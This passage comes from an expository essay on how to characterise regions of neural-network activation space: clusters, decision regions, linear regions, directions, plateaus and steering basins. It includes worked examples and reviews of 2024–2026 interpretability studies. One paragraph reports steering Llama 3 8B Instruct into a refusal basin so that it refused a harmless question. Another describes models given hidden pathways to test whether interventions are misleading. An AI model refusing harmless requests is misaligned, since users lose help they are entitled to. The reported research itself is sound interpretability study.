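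Decision regions have the opposite weakness. Townsend points out that in some of Azhar's example networks, the activation points filled only a small part of each region. Most of each region was therefore a prediction about inputs that nobody had presented to the network.

### An input on which the methods disagree

The example network's new input is slightly closer to class B's points than to class A's (distances of 1.17 and 1.20), but its score of 0.2 puts it in class A.

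A clustering method that allows for noise would probably leave the new input out of both clusters, because the members of each labelled pair are at most 0.22 apart. On Shea's account, the hidden layer would then have no cluster to represent the input's class, even though the network gives an answer. If the method instead assigns every point to the nearest cluster, the hidden layer represents the input as a B while the output unit indicates an A. Shea expects misrepresentation in a hidden layer usually to cause a wrong answer, so this would be an exception if the new input really is an A.

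On Azhar's account, the new input lies in class A's decision region and has the same content as A1. With thresholds of ±0.5, it falls in the undecided band and has neither content.

The example network has no linear regions, but the version with three ReLU units does. In that version the answer is again A, but the input's code does not determine the class, because the input's linear region contains points of both classes. An analyst has to apply the region's affine map to the input to find its class.

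The nearest cluster centre and the network give different classes in two wedges that together cover about 10% of the square. The wedges lie between the line of points equally far from the two centres, *h*₂ = −1.03*h*₁ + 0.025, and the decision boundary, *h*₂ = −0.67*h*₁ − 0.1. These lines cross near (0.34, −0.33). All four labelled points lie outside the wedges, so checking them cannot reveal the disagreement. Complete neural collapse would remove it, because the network would then always choose the class with the nearest mean.

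The decision region explains the network's answer better than the clusters do, because the readout never calculates a distance to a cluster centre. But the decision region doesn't show how unusual the new input is. The clusters show that the input is far from every labelled example, and its distance of 0.06 from the boundary shows that the answer is fragile. It makes sense to report the decision region along with both distances.

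### Whether a cluster must lie inside one decision region

Townsend argues that a cluster of correctly classified points would have to be a sub-region of the corresponding decision region. This is true in the last hidden layer when each cluster matches one output class. Shea's procedure drops misclassified inputs, so every remaining point in a class A cluster lies in class A's region. That region is convex, so it also contains the space between the points. In an earlier layer, the recorded points still lie in the region, but the space between them may not.

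The claim fails when a cluster is broader than the output classes. NETtalk's hidden layer grouped all the vowels together, but the network had to give different vowels different sounds, so the vowel cluster stretched across several decision regions. Shea explicitly allows such clusters and gives other examples, including a Hinton network that answered questions about family relationships. Its internal structure became sensitive to age and nationality, although neither was supplied as a feature in training. A cluster for one nationality would contain inputs with many different answers.

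The same thing can happen in the example network. Suppose we add a second output unit with a score of *h*₁ − *h*₂. This score is 0.1 for A1 and −0.1 for A2, so the new unit's boundary runs between them. The two points are still 0.14 apart and form a cluster, as before.

A cluster of correctly classified points still lies within the combined decision regions of the classes it contains. Clusters can therefore stand for intermediate categories that no output unit indicates, while decision regions can do so only if the analyst joins several of them. The output layer gives no reason to join the regions for vowels rather than those for some arbitrary set of sounds, so the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the clusters.

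### How decision regions are built from parts of linear regions

In an earlier layer, a class's decision region is made up of the pieces of linear regions that the network assigns to that class. The network with three ReLU units has the following pieces.

| Spline code | Score within the region | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 0.4 | A throughout |
| 111 | 3*h*₂ + 0.4 | A if *h*₂ > −0.13, otherwise B |
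| 011 | −*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 0.3 | A if *h*₂ > (*h*₁ − 0.3)/2, otherwise B |
| 001 | *h*₂ + 0.3 | A if *h*₂ > −0.3, otherwise B |
| 110 | 2*h*₂ − 0.1 | B throughout |
| 010 | *h*₂ − *h*₁ − 0.2 | B throughout |
| 000 | −0.2 | B throughout |

Class A's decision region consists of all of region 101 and the upper parts of three other linear regions. The decision boundary splits each of those three in two, so the seven linear regions become ten pieces. Each piece lies inside one linear region and one decision region, but neither kind of region always lies inside the other.

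The joined region is not convex. The points (−0.3, −0.29) and (0.4, −0.13) belong to class A, but their midpoint belongs to class B.

A cluster can cross the borders between linear regions without crossing a decision boundary. A1 and A2 have different codes, but the network assigns the areas around both to class A. No ReLU units remain between the last hidden layer and the readout, so that layer's whole activation space is one linear region. The practical choice there is between clusters and decision regions.

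### How rescaling a unit changes the clusters

Clusters in a ReLU network depend on a choice of scale that has no effect on what the network does. For any positive number α, ReLU(α*z*) = α ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026).

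Suppose three inputs produce the points P, Q and R in a layer with two ReLU units. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the first axis stretches tenfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0.1, 1.0) | (1, 1.0) |
| Q | (0.3, 1.0) | (3, 1.0) |
| R | (0.1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| Distance from P to Q | 0.2 | 2 |
| Distance from P to R | 0.5 | 0.5 |

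P's nearest neighbour was Q and is now R. A method that merges the closest points first would pair P with Q in one network and with R in the other, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

Decision regions stretch along with the axis and keep their members. If the score was 5*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2.2, it becomes 0.5*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2.2. P, Q and R still score −0.7, 0.3 and −0.2, so Q stays in class A and P and R stay in class B. Linear regions keep their members too, because every later unit receives the same total input.

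#### Relative distance and copied units

Shea calls the scale of activation space arbitrary and argues that clusters require only relative closeness. This argument covers multiplying every axis by the same number, but not rescaling only one axis, which changes the relative distances.

The rule applies to ReLU but not to tanh. The corresponding change for a tanh unit flips the signs of its weights and bias, which reflects the space and leaves all distances the same. But distances can be changed in other ways. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study all the changes of this type that they can identify in networks with one hidden layer. They prove that such changes affect hidden activity in three ways: by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding new ones.

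Duplicating a unit can change the distances between points without changing the network's output, whatever the activation function. If seven identical copies replace the first unit and share its outgoing weight equally, the distance from P to Q grows to 0.2 × √7 ≈ 0.53, which is more than the 0.5 from P to R. Adding a unit with outgoing weights of zero also leaves the output unchanged, but it adds an axis along which points can separate into new clusters.

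These changes can completely transform the geometry, which Theiss and colleagues describe with a table of the similarities between hidden patterns for every pair of inputs. They prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this table can come arbitrarily close to a perfect positive or perfect negative correlation with any chosen reference table, without changing the network's function. The inputs must be affinely independent, which is typical when there are no more inputs than input units. For 100 photographs, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough.

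#### Weighting distance by its effect

Another reply is to standardise each unit before measuring distance, by dividing its activations by their standard deviation. This cancels any rescaling. If only P, Q and R are recorded, it makes Q and R equally far from P. But it also makes a unit with no influence on the output count as much towards the distance as any other.

Weighting each axis by the size of the unit's outgoing weights avoids that problem. With weights of 5 and 1, Q is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 from P and R is 0.5 away. The rescaling leaves both distances unchanged, because the weight shrinks tenfold as the axis stretches tenfold. But replacing the unit of weight 5 with seven copies, each with a seventh of its weight, reduces Q's distance from P to 0.38. P's nearest neighbour then changes again, from R to Q.

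A more robust measure compares the totals that two points produce in the next layer. Splitting a unit into copies or adding a unit with no outgoing weight does not change those totals. However, this measure makes clusters depend on the later weights, so they differ much less from decision regions. The two still disagree about the new input, whose score of 0.2 is 3.8 from B1's score and 4.3 from A1's.

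Shea proposes a related refinement called processing topography analysis. The analyst measures how much a small step from each position in the layer changes the next layer's response, then chooses a threshold to separate large changes from small ones. The threshold should divide the space into about as many regions as there were clusters. The analyst then considers merging clusters that share a region and splitting clusters that cross a border, while checking that the results can have simple contents.

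In the example network, a very small step from the new input straight across the decision boundary changes the output by about 3.5 times the step's length. The same step from A1 changes it by about 0.002 times the length. The analysis would therefore find a sensitive strip along the boundary and a flat area on either side. Shea's refinement nearly reproduces Azhar's regions when applied this way.

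#### Scales that training prefers

The best reply is that training is not equally likely to produce every equivalent network. If a unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and its outgoing weights each have a length of 1, their squared lengths add up to 2. The tenfold rescaling raises this sum to 100.01. Weight decay penalises large sums, so it favours the balanced version.

Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all versions of a network with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same similarity table, and so the same geometry, whatever their width. Each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output, and units that contribute nothing disappear. Rupa found that activations returned to a characteristic length after rescaling, which also suggests that training favors certain scales, although Rupa rescaled whole layers rather than single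 units.

This reply justifies the use of clusters in networks that training has brought close to the minimum, but it doesn't support the claim that the function alone determines them. The proof also covers only one hidden layer. An analyst can test a particular set of clusters by rescaling units to balance their weights and repeating the analysis. Clusters that disappear probably reflected the units' scales.

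### When features combine

Directions are an alternative to all three kinds of region, and they have an advantage when many features can be present at the same time. Twenty independent yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ combinations, so giving each combination its own region would take more than a million regions, whereas twenty directions are enough to describe them all.

Wiles and Ollila addressed this problem in *Intersecting regions*. They trained a network with 20 hidden units to reproduce a description of each of 100 scenes, and recorded the hidden activity. Each scene had two locations, and each location was either empty or contained an object with one of three shapes and one of three colours. This gives 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 possible states per location, and 10² = 100 scenes.

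They then used canonical discriminant analysis, which finds the projections of a space that best separate groups the analyst has chosen. When they grouped the scenes by colour, the points formed ten clusters, and they arranged these clusters into four overlapping regions. One region contained every scene with a red object and another every scene with a blue object. Scenes with one red and one blue object lay where these two regions overlapped. Grouping the same points by shape gave another four overlapping regions.

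If the scenes also had a blue or green background, there would be 200 of them. A description with a separate state for every scene would double in size, while Wiles and Ollila's description would need only two more overlapping regions. They suggest that a network could create these regions by dividing the space along an unused dimension, perpendicular to the existing groups, which is very close to adding a direction.

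The experiment shows that a few overlapping regions can describe many combinations, but it is weaker evidence that training produced those regions. The analysts chose the groups in advance, they did not compare against an untrained network, and separating 100 points is fairly easy in 20 dimensions. The network with 20 hidden units even separated scenes by their number of objects, which the task did not require, but a network with eight hidden units did not.

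Shea also allows that if clusters lie around the positions *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, the third can mean that the input has both of the properties that the first two stand for. But the sum of two positions may lie outside the activation space. For example, (0.85, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9) add up to (1.15, 1.1), which tanh units can't reach because their activations are always below 1.

Linear regions have a more serious problem with combinations. Black and colleagues concede that their polytopes do not yet provide a description in terms of features that people can understand independently of one another. They compare clustering to describing each activation point with a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time. Clusters of cheerful and gloomy French sentences would have separate entries, with nothing to indicate that both are French.

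They respond that a combination of features may have an effect that differs from the sum of its parts, because each set of active features can switch a different set of later units on or off. They expect these effects to have some structure, and suggest looking for directions among spline codes as well as clustering them.

A layer can also store many features as directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number it can store grows exponentially with the number of units, even if later processing reads each feature linearly. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another to some extent.

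Directions also have plenty of experimental support. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness or refusal, and that moving activations along them reliably changes the corresponding behaviour. But the paper also concludes that language models almost certainly don't encode all features as universal, independent directions.

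### Curved and local structure in language models

Days of the week are a clear exception to the strong claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that language models arrange periodic concepts like these in a circle. On a circle, Sunday can be next to Monday instead of at the opposite end of a line. The survey also stresses that evidence for a linear representation of one feature does not apply to other features.

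A circle is not necessarily evidence for regions, because it fits in a plane, and someone who favours directions can allow a feature to use two of them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) presents a harder case for directions, in which a language model's activity varies with two quantities, μ and σ. The paper traced one curve by varying μ and another by varying σ, then combined the curves to predict where activity should lie when both changed. The measured positions did not match these predictions, which should have held if the two quantities had independent, additive effects.

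Claims about directions can also depend on how the axes are scaled. Stretching one axis keeps straight lines straight but can change the angles between them. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the first axis is stretched tenfold, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are almost parallel (their cosine is 0.98). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Someone who claims that two features are perpendicular, for instance, needs a reason for choosing one scale over another.

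Local regions can approximate curves. Seven straight pieces joined end to end can follow a circle to within 10% of its radius, and each piece has its own direction. The mixture model of Shafran and colleagues applies the same idea in more dimensions, describing each activation point by a cloud's centre and an offset from it. Neighbouring clouds often cover parts of a larger theme. Among 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

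Shafran and colleagues compared their method with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation point as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that applies everywhere. They took 50 activation points for each method and weighted each part of a description by its size. On average, 96% of the mixture model's description was interpretable, compared with 29% for the autoencoders. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because graduate students judged the offsets by whether an activation point's neighbours shared a concept, while a language model judged whether the autoencoders' existing feature labels suited the text.

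They also tested which parts of the activity carried particular information, and found that some information depended on the region and some on directions within it. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres alone located a place's continent, language and country about as well as the full method did, with scores of 86, 64 and 59. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, removing the offsets cut the score from 80 to 39.

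On these tasks, distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to find a set of directions that is the same throughout the space, did better in six of eight comparisons. The local method has therefore not made global directions obsolete, but this result doesn't show that they are the better description, because distributed alignment search had the advantage of labels. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the mixture model to models that process both images and text, where finding regions that contain both is a further difficulty.

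*The Shape of Beliefs* describes a 2025 hypothesis that combines the two approaches. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a convex region, and an activation is the sum of one point from each relevant region. Twenty concepts would need twenty regions rather than a million. The drawback is that the same activation can usually be split into such points in more than one way.

The choice therefore depends largely on whether the features exclude one another. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes needs only ten decision regions, and directions would add little to an account of its answers. But a sentence can be French, cheerful and about Monday at once, and if each combination needed its own region, the number of regions would multiply with every new feature. For language models, directions or small sets of them are the better starting point, with local regions used where the effects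 of features vary across the space.

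## Testing whether a region matters to what the network does

Recorded activity alone can't establish whether a network's behaviour depends on its clusters, or on any other observed pattern, because that is a question about cause and effect. This question doesn't arise for decision regions, because the network's outputs define them.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear readout, trained on recorded hidden activity to predict some property of the input. If the probe predicts the property accurately, the activity contains information about that property, but the network may not use that information.

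Suppose that in the example network, photographs A1 and B2 were taken outdoors and A2 and B1 indoors. A probe that classifies a photograph as "outdoors" whenever *h*₁ − *h*₂ is positive gets all four right. If we move A1's activation point from (0.9, 0.8) to (0.75, 0.9), *h*₁ − *h*₂ falls from 0.1 to −0.15 and the probe's classification changes to "indoors". The network's score stays at 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 4.5.

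A probe can also succeed because of its own training. A linear probe on *n* units can usually fit any yes-or-no labels for *n* + 1 inputs, so a probe on NETtalk's 80 hidden units could fit random labels for 81 inputs. Testing the probe on new inputs guards against this, and training the same probe on an untrained network shows how much information the inputs supply by themselves. Neither check shows that the later layers use the information.

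Methods that look for features without labels have the same limitation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) worry in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that sparse autoencoders find some features only because a concept is frequent in the data, not because the model uses it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that researchers often treat interventions as the final test of whether such features are meaningful.

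### Moving from one activation point to another

The usual intervention is activation patching, which replaces a layer's activity in the middle of a run. To look for a border between two regions, an experimenter can patch in a series of points:

1. Record the activation points that two inputs produce at the chosen layer.
2. Run the network on the first input, but replace its activity at that layer with a point part of the way towards the second.
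3. Let the later layers finish, and measure how far the output has moved from the original.
4. Repeat in small steps along the whole path and plot the results.

If the two points lie in different regions that matter to the output, the curve should be flat near each end and steep where the path crosses the border. The curve's shape is hard to interpret without comparisons. Moving a similar distance in a random direction shows whether the destination matters or only the distance. Moving between two inputs of the same class should barely change the output. Repeating the test on an untrained network shows how much of the curve's shape comes from the architecture.

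The table shows these comparisons for the example network. The random direction leads from A1 to the point (−0.9, 0.8), and the two untrained readouts keep the bias of 0.3.

| Path | Readout weights | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to B1 | 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.42 | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| A1 to A2 | 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A1 in a random direction | 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
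| A1 to B1 | −0.5, 0.2 (untrained) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A1 to B1 | −5, 2 (untrained, larger) | −0.99 | −0.80 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On the path from A1 to B1, the score at a fraction *t* of the way is 4.5 − 8.1*t*. The class changes at *t* = 0.56, where the score reaches zero. The random path stays in class A for its full length of 1.80. After the same distance on the path to B1, the score is already −0.94, so the output depends on where the move goes.

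### Plateaus that come from the output function

Tanh alone produces the flat ends in the first row of the table. The score falls in a straight line, so the expected pattern of flat ends and a steep middle is not evidence of structure in the hidden layer. With small untrained weights, the output rises almost in a straight line, but untrained weights ten times as large produce flat ends again. A plateau can therefore reflect the size of the weights, which is a good reason to measure the output before any squashing function and to compare networks with weights of similar size.

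The version of the network with three ReLU units has a plateau with a different cause, the units between the hidden layer and the output. Its scores at the same five points are 2.8, 1.68, 0.5, −0.03 and −0.2. All three ReLU units are off for the last 13% of the path, so the score stays at exactly −0.2 even before it reaches any output function. The path crosses three borders between linear regions, at 33%, 55% and 87%, but the class changes only once, at 73%.

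*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student thesis proposal, formally defines the plateau of an activation point *a* as the connected set of points around *a* whose outputs lie within a chosen radius *r* of the output for *a*. Any continuous network has a plateau of some size around every point, even before training, so finding one is not a discovery. A plateau's size depends on *r*. In the example, A1's plateau covers 37% of the path to B1 if *r* is 0.1 and 49% if *r* is 0.5.

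A fixed radius can also mislead when two networks' outputs vary by different amounts. With *r* = 0.5, the untrained network with small weights has a plateau covering 92% of the path, nearly twice as much as the trained network's, only because its output barely changes. Dividing each change in output by the total change along the path avoids this problem.

### Stable regions in language models

In a language model, interpolation experiments usually change the residual stream, the running total of activity at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Heimersheim and Mendel ran an early version on GPT-2 small with ten-token passages. They rotated the activation at the last position, early in the model, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. When they started from an activation produced by real text, the predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached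 about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations, the predictions changed at once.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) applied interpolation to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They call an area a stable region if small changes hardly affect the output within it but strongly affect the output at its border. A stable region resembles a decision region, except that the points in it share a whole pattern of output rather than just the top-ranked class.

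One experiment used pairs of prompts and replaced the activity at the last position after the first layer with 50 evenly spaced blends of the two prompts' activity. For each blend, it measured the distance of the output after the last layer from the output at the start of the path, then divided this by the distance at the end of the path. These outputs were taken before the softmax, so the softmax cannot have flattened the ends of the curve.

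Janiak and colleagues first tried six hand-written pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last word. In three pairs the prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", and the curves were flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. In the other three the prompts were similar, such as a dusty book giving off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", and the curves were close to straight. The researchers conclude that the similar prompts probably share a stable region.

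A straight curve is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a network without stable regions would also produce one. Dividing by the final distance also hides how large the total change was. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

The team then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. Untrained models gave nearly straight curves. The jump grew steeper during training, though the steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The jump was also steeper in larger models. On flat slices through three activation points, a smooth blend of outputs gradually separated into solid areas with sharp borders, and some areas seemed to split during training. So the architecture alone does not explain the sharp borders, though larger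 weights might.

Stable regions also seem to be much larger than linear regions. Janiak and colleagues compared the signs of the units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at the two ends of each path. The path typically crossed one border between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units changed sign. This is a low estimate of the number of borders between linear regions that the path crossed, since it leaves out the other layers and any unit that changed sign twice. The result supports the idea that any meaning linear regions have lies in large groups of them. But the team did not measure the size or number of stable regions directly.

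They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later measured plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, by rotating activations. Because the two studies used different methods, it is unclear whether the earlier exception came from the model or the method.

### How plateaus build up through the layers

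Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. The curve became a little flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle with each layer between the patch and the measurement. To find which components caused this, they fixed every attention block's output at its average over the path, which made little difference. Doing the same to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary units that alternate with attention, removed the plateaus completely.

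They then measured how strongly each MLP's output responded to small changes in its input. The response peaked at the border between plateaus, and its effects roughly multiplied from layer to layer. For example, if each of 30 layers stretched distances by 10% near the border and shrank them by 5% elsewhere, distances would grow about 17-fold at the border and shrink to about a fifth within the plateaus. So a sharp border can come from many small effects, without any single layer making the classification.

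The number of units that changed sign per unit of distance also rose moderately at the border. It didn't rise anywhere along the path for a pair without plateaus. As in GPT-2 small, these sign changes do not mark exact linear regions. Humayun and colleagues found that borders are concentrated near class boundaries, and this result agrees with theirs and extends it to the hidden layers of a language model. We don't yet know whether the density of borders adds anything to the measured sensitivity.

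### What plateaus are evidence for

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than it has dimensions. Because these features interfere with each other, later layers should suppress small amounts of noise while still responding to real features. Plateaus fit this prediction, but a commenter on their report offered a simpler explanation. A model that performs well must produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so its output should change little around any activation that real text produces. Training does not require the same stability around activations that never occur.

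Heimersheim replied that this explains why plateaus would be useful but not how the model produces them. The output function could not be the whole explanation, because the difference between their two kinds of move disappeared when they patched at the twelfth layer instead of the second. Shinkle and Heimersheim's later account in terms of MLPs explains much of the mechanism, but it is compatible with either reason for that mechanism.

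Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that moving towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction. In a note added in September 2024, they expressed less confidence in this result, because the choice of baseline might explain much of it. Random directions with equal variation on every axis had far less effect than random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a completely random direction is almost perpendicular to all the directions the later layers use, so nearly any other kind of direction will have a larger effect.

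Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific prediction, that a move along one feature should leave a plateau sooner than a move of the same size split between two features. They described the edge of the plateau by

(*x*/*x*₁)*ᵖ* + (*y*/*x*₂)*ᵖ* = 1,

where *x* and *y* are the amounts of movement along two perpendicular directions, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts that break the plateau when used alone. If *p* is 2, the edge is an ellipse and the two directions have no special status. If *p* is greater than 2, an even mixture has to go further.

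The average *p* was 2.42 for directions that separate prompts differing in one concept, such as gender or programming language, 2.28 for directions from sparse autoencoders, and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired activations, the strictest control. The average *p* fell gradually towards 2 as the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones. The result for concept directions held in all six models and when the researchers changed the layers, threshold and measure.

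These differences are consistent but small. If two directions each break the plateau at the same distance when used alone, a *p* of 2.42 means that an even mixture of them has to go about 6% further. The maximum, for an infinitely large *p*, is 41%. The true features could have a higher *p* than these approximations to them. In a small artificial network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than error correction, and that a high *p* is probably not enough to identify a feature. Their result suggests that directions influence the shape of stable regions, so partitioning the layer into regions does not rule out describing it by directions.

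### Using the regions to predict an intervention

If stable regions matter to behaviour, knowing where they are should help an experimenter change the output. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation vector along circles that kept its length constant and measured how quickly the activations several layers later changed. They call areas of slow change basins.

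On a circle through two activations from real text, activity in later layers changed quickly somewhere between the two. This barrier suggests that they lay in separate basins. Artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation had no such barrier and generally shared a basin. The height of the barrier separated real from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abrahao had found that random clouds, matched to real activations in a similar way, formed k-means groups almost as well separated as the real ones. The responses of later layers may therefore reveal structure that clustering misses, although the two studies used different models and measures.

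Finlayson and colleagues then tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activity to change what it does. They made Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese by adding the difference between its average activations for English and Chinese text. A fixed steering strength can fall short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it, so they adjusted the strength for each activation to land at the basin's lowest point, where later activity changed most slowly.

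| Method | Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed strength, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Strength set by the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each case | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The tuned strength came from 1,000 Wikipedia examples, while the basin method, except in rare cases without a second basin, used no information about which strengths had worked. The basin method still did slightly better on Wikipedia and clearly better on other text, which is good evidence that the basins help to predict behaviour. The gap between the basin method and the last row shows that the lowest point of the basin is often not the best target.

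They also steered Llama 3 8B Instruct at the first token of its reply to a harmless question about why the sky is blue. Moving that one activation into the basin associated with refusals made the model refuse to answer, and activations at later tokens tended to fall in that basin too. This is a single illustrated case, whereas the language test covered 20,000 tokens.

### Activity that no input would produce

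A blend of two real activation points may be a point that no input can produce, like the midpoint (1, 1) in the tiny ReLU network. The output there shows how the later layers respond to an activation they never receive from any real input. In the experiments with unrelated passages, even the far end of the path was artificial, because it combined the second passage's activation at the last position with the first passage's earlier words, which later attention layers could still use.

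Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations of one class fill a circle of radius *r*. If an experimenter combines the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point, the new point lies √2 × *r* from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

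Such a departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but misleading if it produces the expected answer by an abnormal route. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, four activations feed three ReLU units, and a positive total means class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B point, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs A, but only because the third unit switches on, which it doesn't do for any real point in either class. Adding the same difference to the other class B point also makes the network output A, but through a unit that a real class A point also uses, so the outputs alone don't distinguish the two cases.

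Distance from real activity doesn't reliably distinguish misleading successes from genuine ones either. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the patched activation to the nearest real one identified the misleading successes worse than chance, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46, because successes through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to real activity than the others.

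Their alternative holds each later unit within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their range (0.82 to 1.00), but not reliably when each unit stayed in its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers used a search that excluded the main directions of variation. Ordinary interpolation doesn't use such a search, so the problem probably affects it less.

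A patch can also change the output simply because it damages the original activity. To test for this, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the activity at a repeated name in two ways, once with activity from a prompt that has a different name there and once with a random vector of the same length as the original. If both change the output equally, the effect comes from the damage and not from anything in the new activity.

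### Normalisation layers

Normalisation can create a sharp jump without any learned border. The straight path from A1 to B1 passes close to the origin, where the activation vector is very short. The vector's direction turns by 2 degrees over the first quarter of the path, 172 degrees over the middle half, and 2 degrees over the last quarter. If the next step rescaled every vector to a standard length, the later layers would receive almost constant activity near both ends of the path and a sudden change between them.

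Janiak and colleagues expect the activation vector to keep roughly the same length along most straight paths in a language model, because the space has so many dimensions. This holds only if the vectors at the two ends point in similar directions. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either. Rotating the vector at a constant length avoids this change, and later studies of plateaus mostly used rotation for this reason or a similar one.

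Normalisation does not seem to be the main cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their experiment on a version without normalisation layers and got almost the same curves. That version was an ordinary GPT-2 Large trained further after the layers were removed, so it may have kept mechanisms it learned with them. Testing a model trained without normalisation from the start would settle the question.

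### Later layers that compensate

A flat curve doesn't prove that a difference in hidden activity is irrelevant. When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components sometimes make up for much of the loss, so the output changes less than the component's normal contribution would suggest. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major model families (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2025). *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that when researchers moved activity off its usual path, it tended to return towards that path, most reliably when they moved it in the middle layers.

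Recording the activity after every layer helps to distinguish differences that later layers don't respond to from differences that they correct. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a difference that no block responds to stays at its original size. If the difference shrinks, some block must have responded by adding something that opposed it. If the output doesn't change, an analyst should therefore check whether the difference survived to the last layer before concluding that the network never used it.

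## Working out what a region would represent

After an analyst has drawn the regions of a hidden layer and shown that the network's output depends on them, the analyst still has to work out what each region represents, if anything. Shea proposes that a cluster represents a property its inputs share. Azhar proposes that a decision region represents the class of input with the strongest statistical link to it. Churchland and two other philosophers, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, instead compare the distances between activation points with relations among things in the world. These approaches can assign different contents to the same activation point, so they can also differ on which inputs the network gets wrong.

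### Shea's rule for clusters

According to Shea, a cluster represents that the current input has a certain property. The property must meet three conditions:

- It is common to the inputs that produce points in the cluster.
- It is distinctive of them, compared with the inputs of the layer's other clusters.
- It is causally or constitutively relevant to whether an input belongs to the output classes.

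A property is constitutively relevant if it is part of what makes something a member of the class. Being a vowel, for example, is part of what makes a sound the one in the middle of "seed". A property is causally relevant if it helps cause membership. For a network that predicted lung disease, smoking would be causally relevant.

All the inputs in NETtalk's vowel cluster are letters in English words, but this property is not distinctive because the inputs in the consonant cluster share it. If the vowels happened to come from words near the start of the training list, that property would be common and distinctive but irrelevant to their sounds. Being a vowel meets all three conditions, so the cluster's content is roughly "this letter has a vowel sound". This is a complete claim that can be true or false of the current input, although the cluster has no separate parts that stand for "this letter"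 and "vowel".

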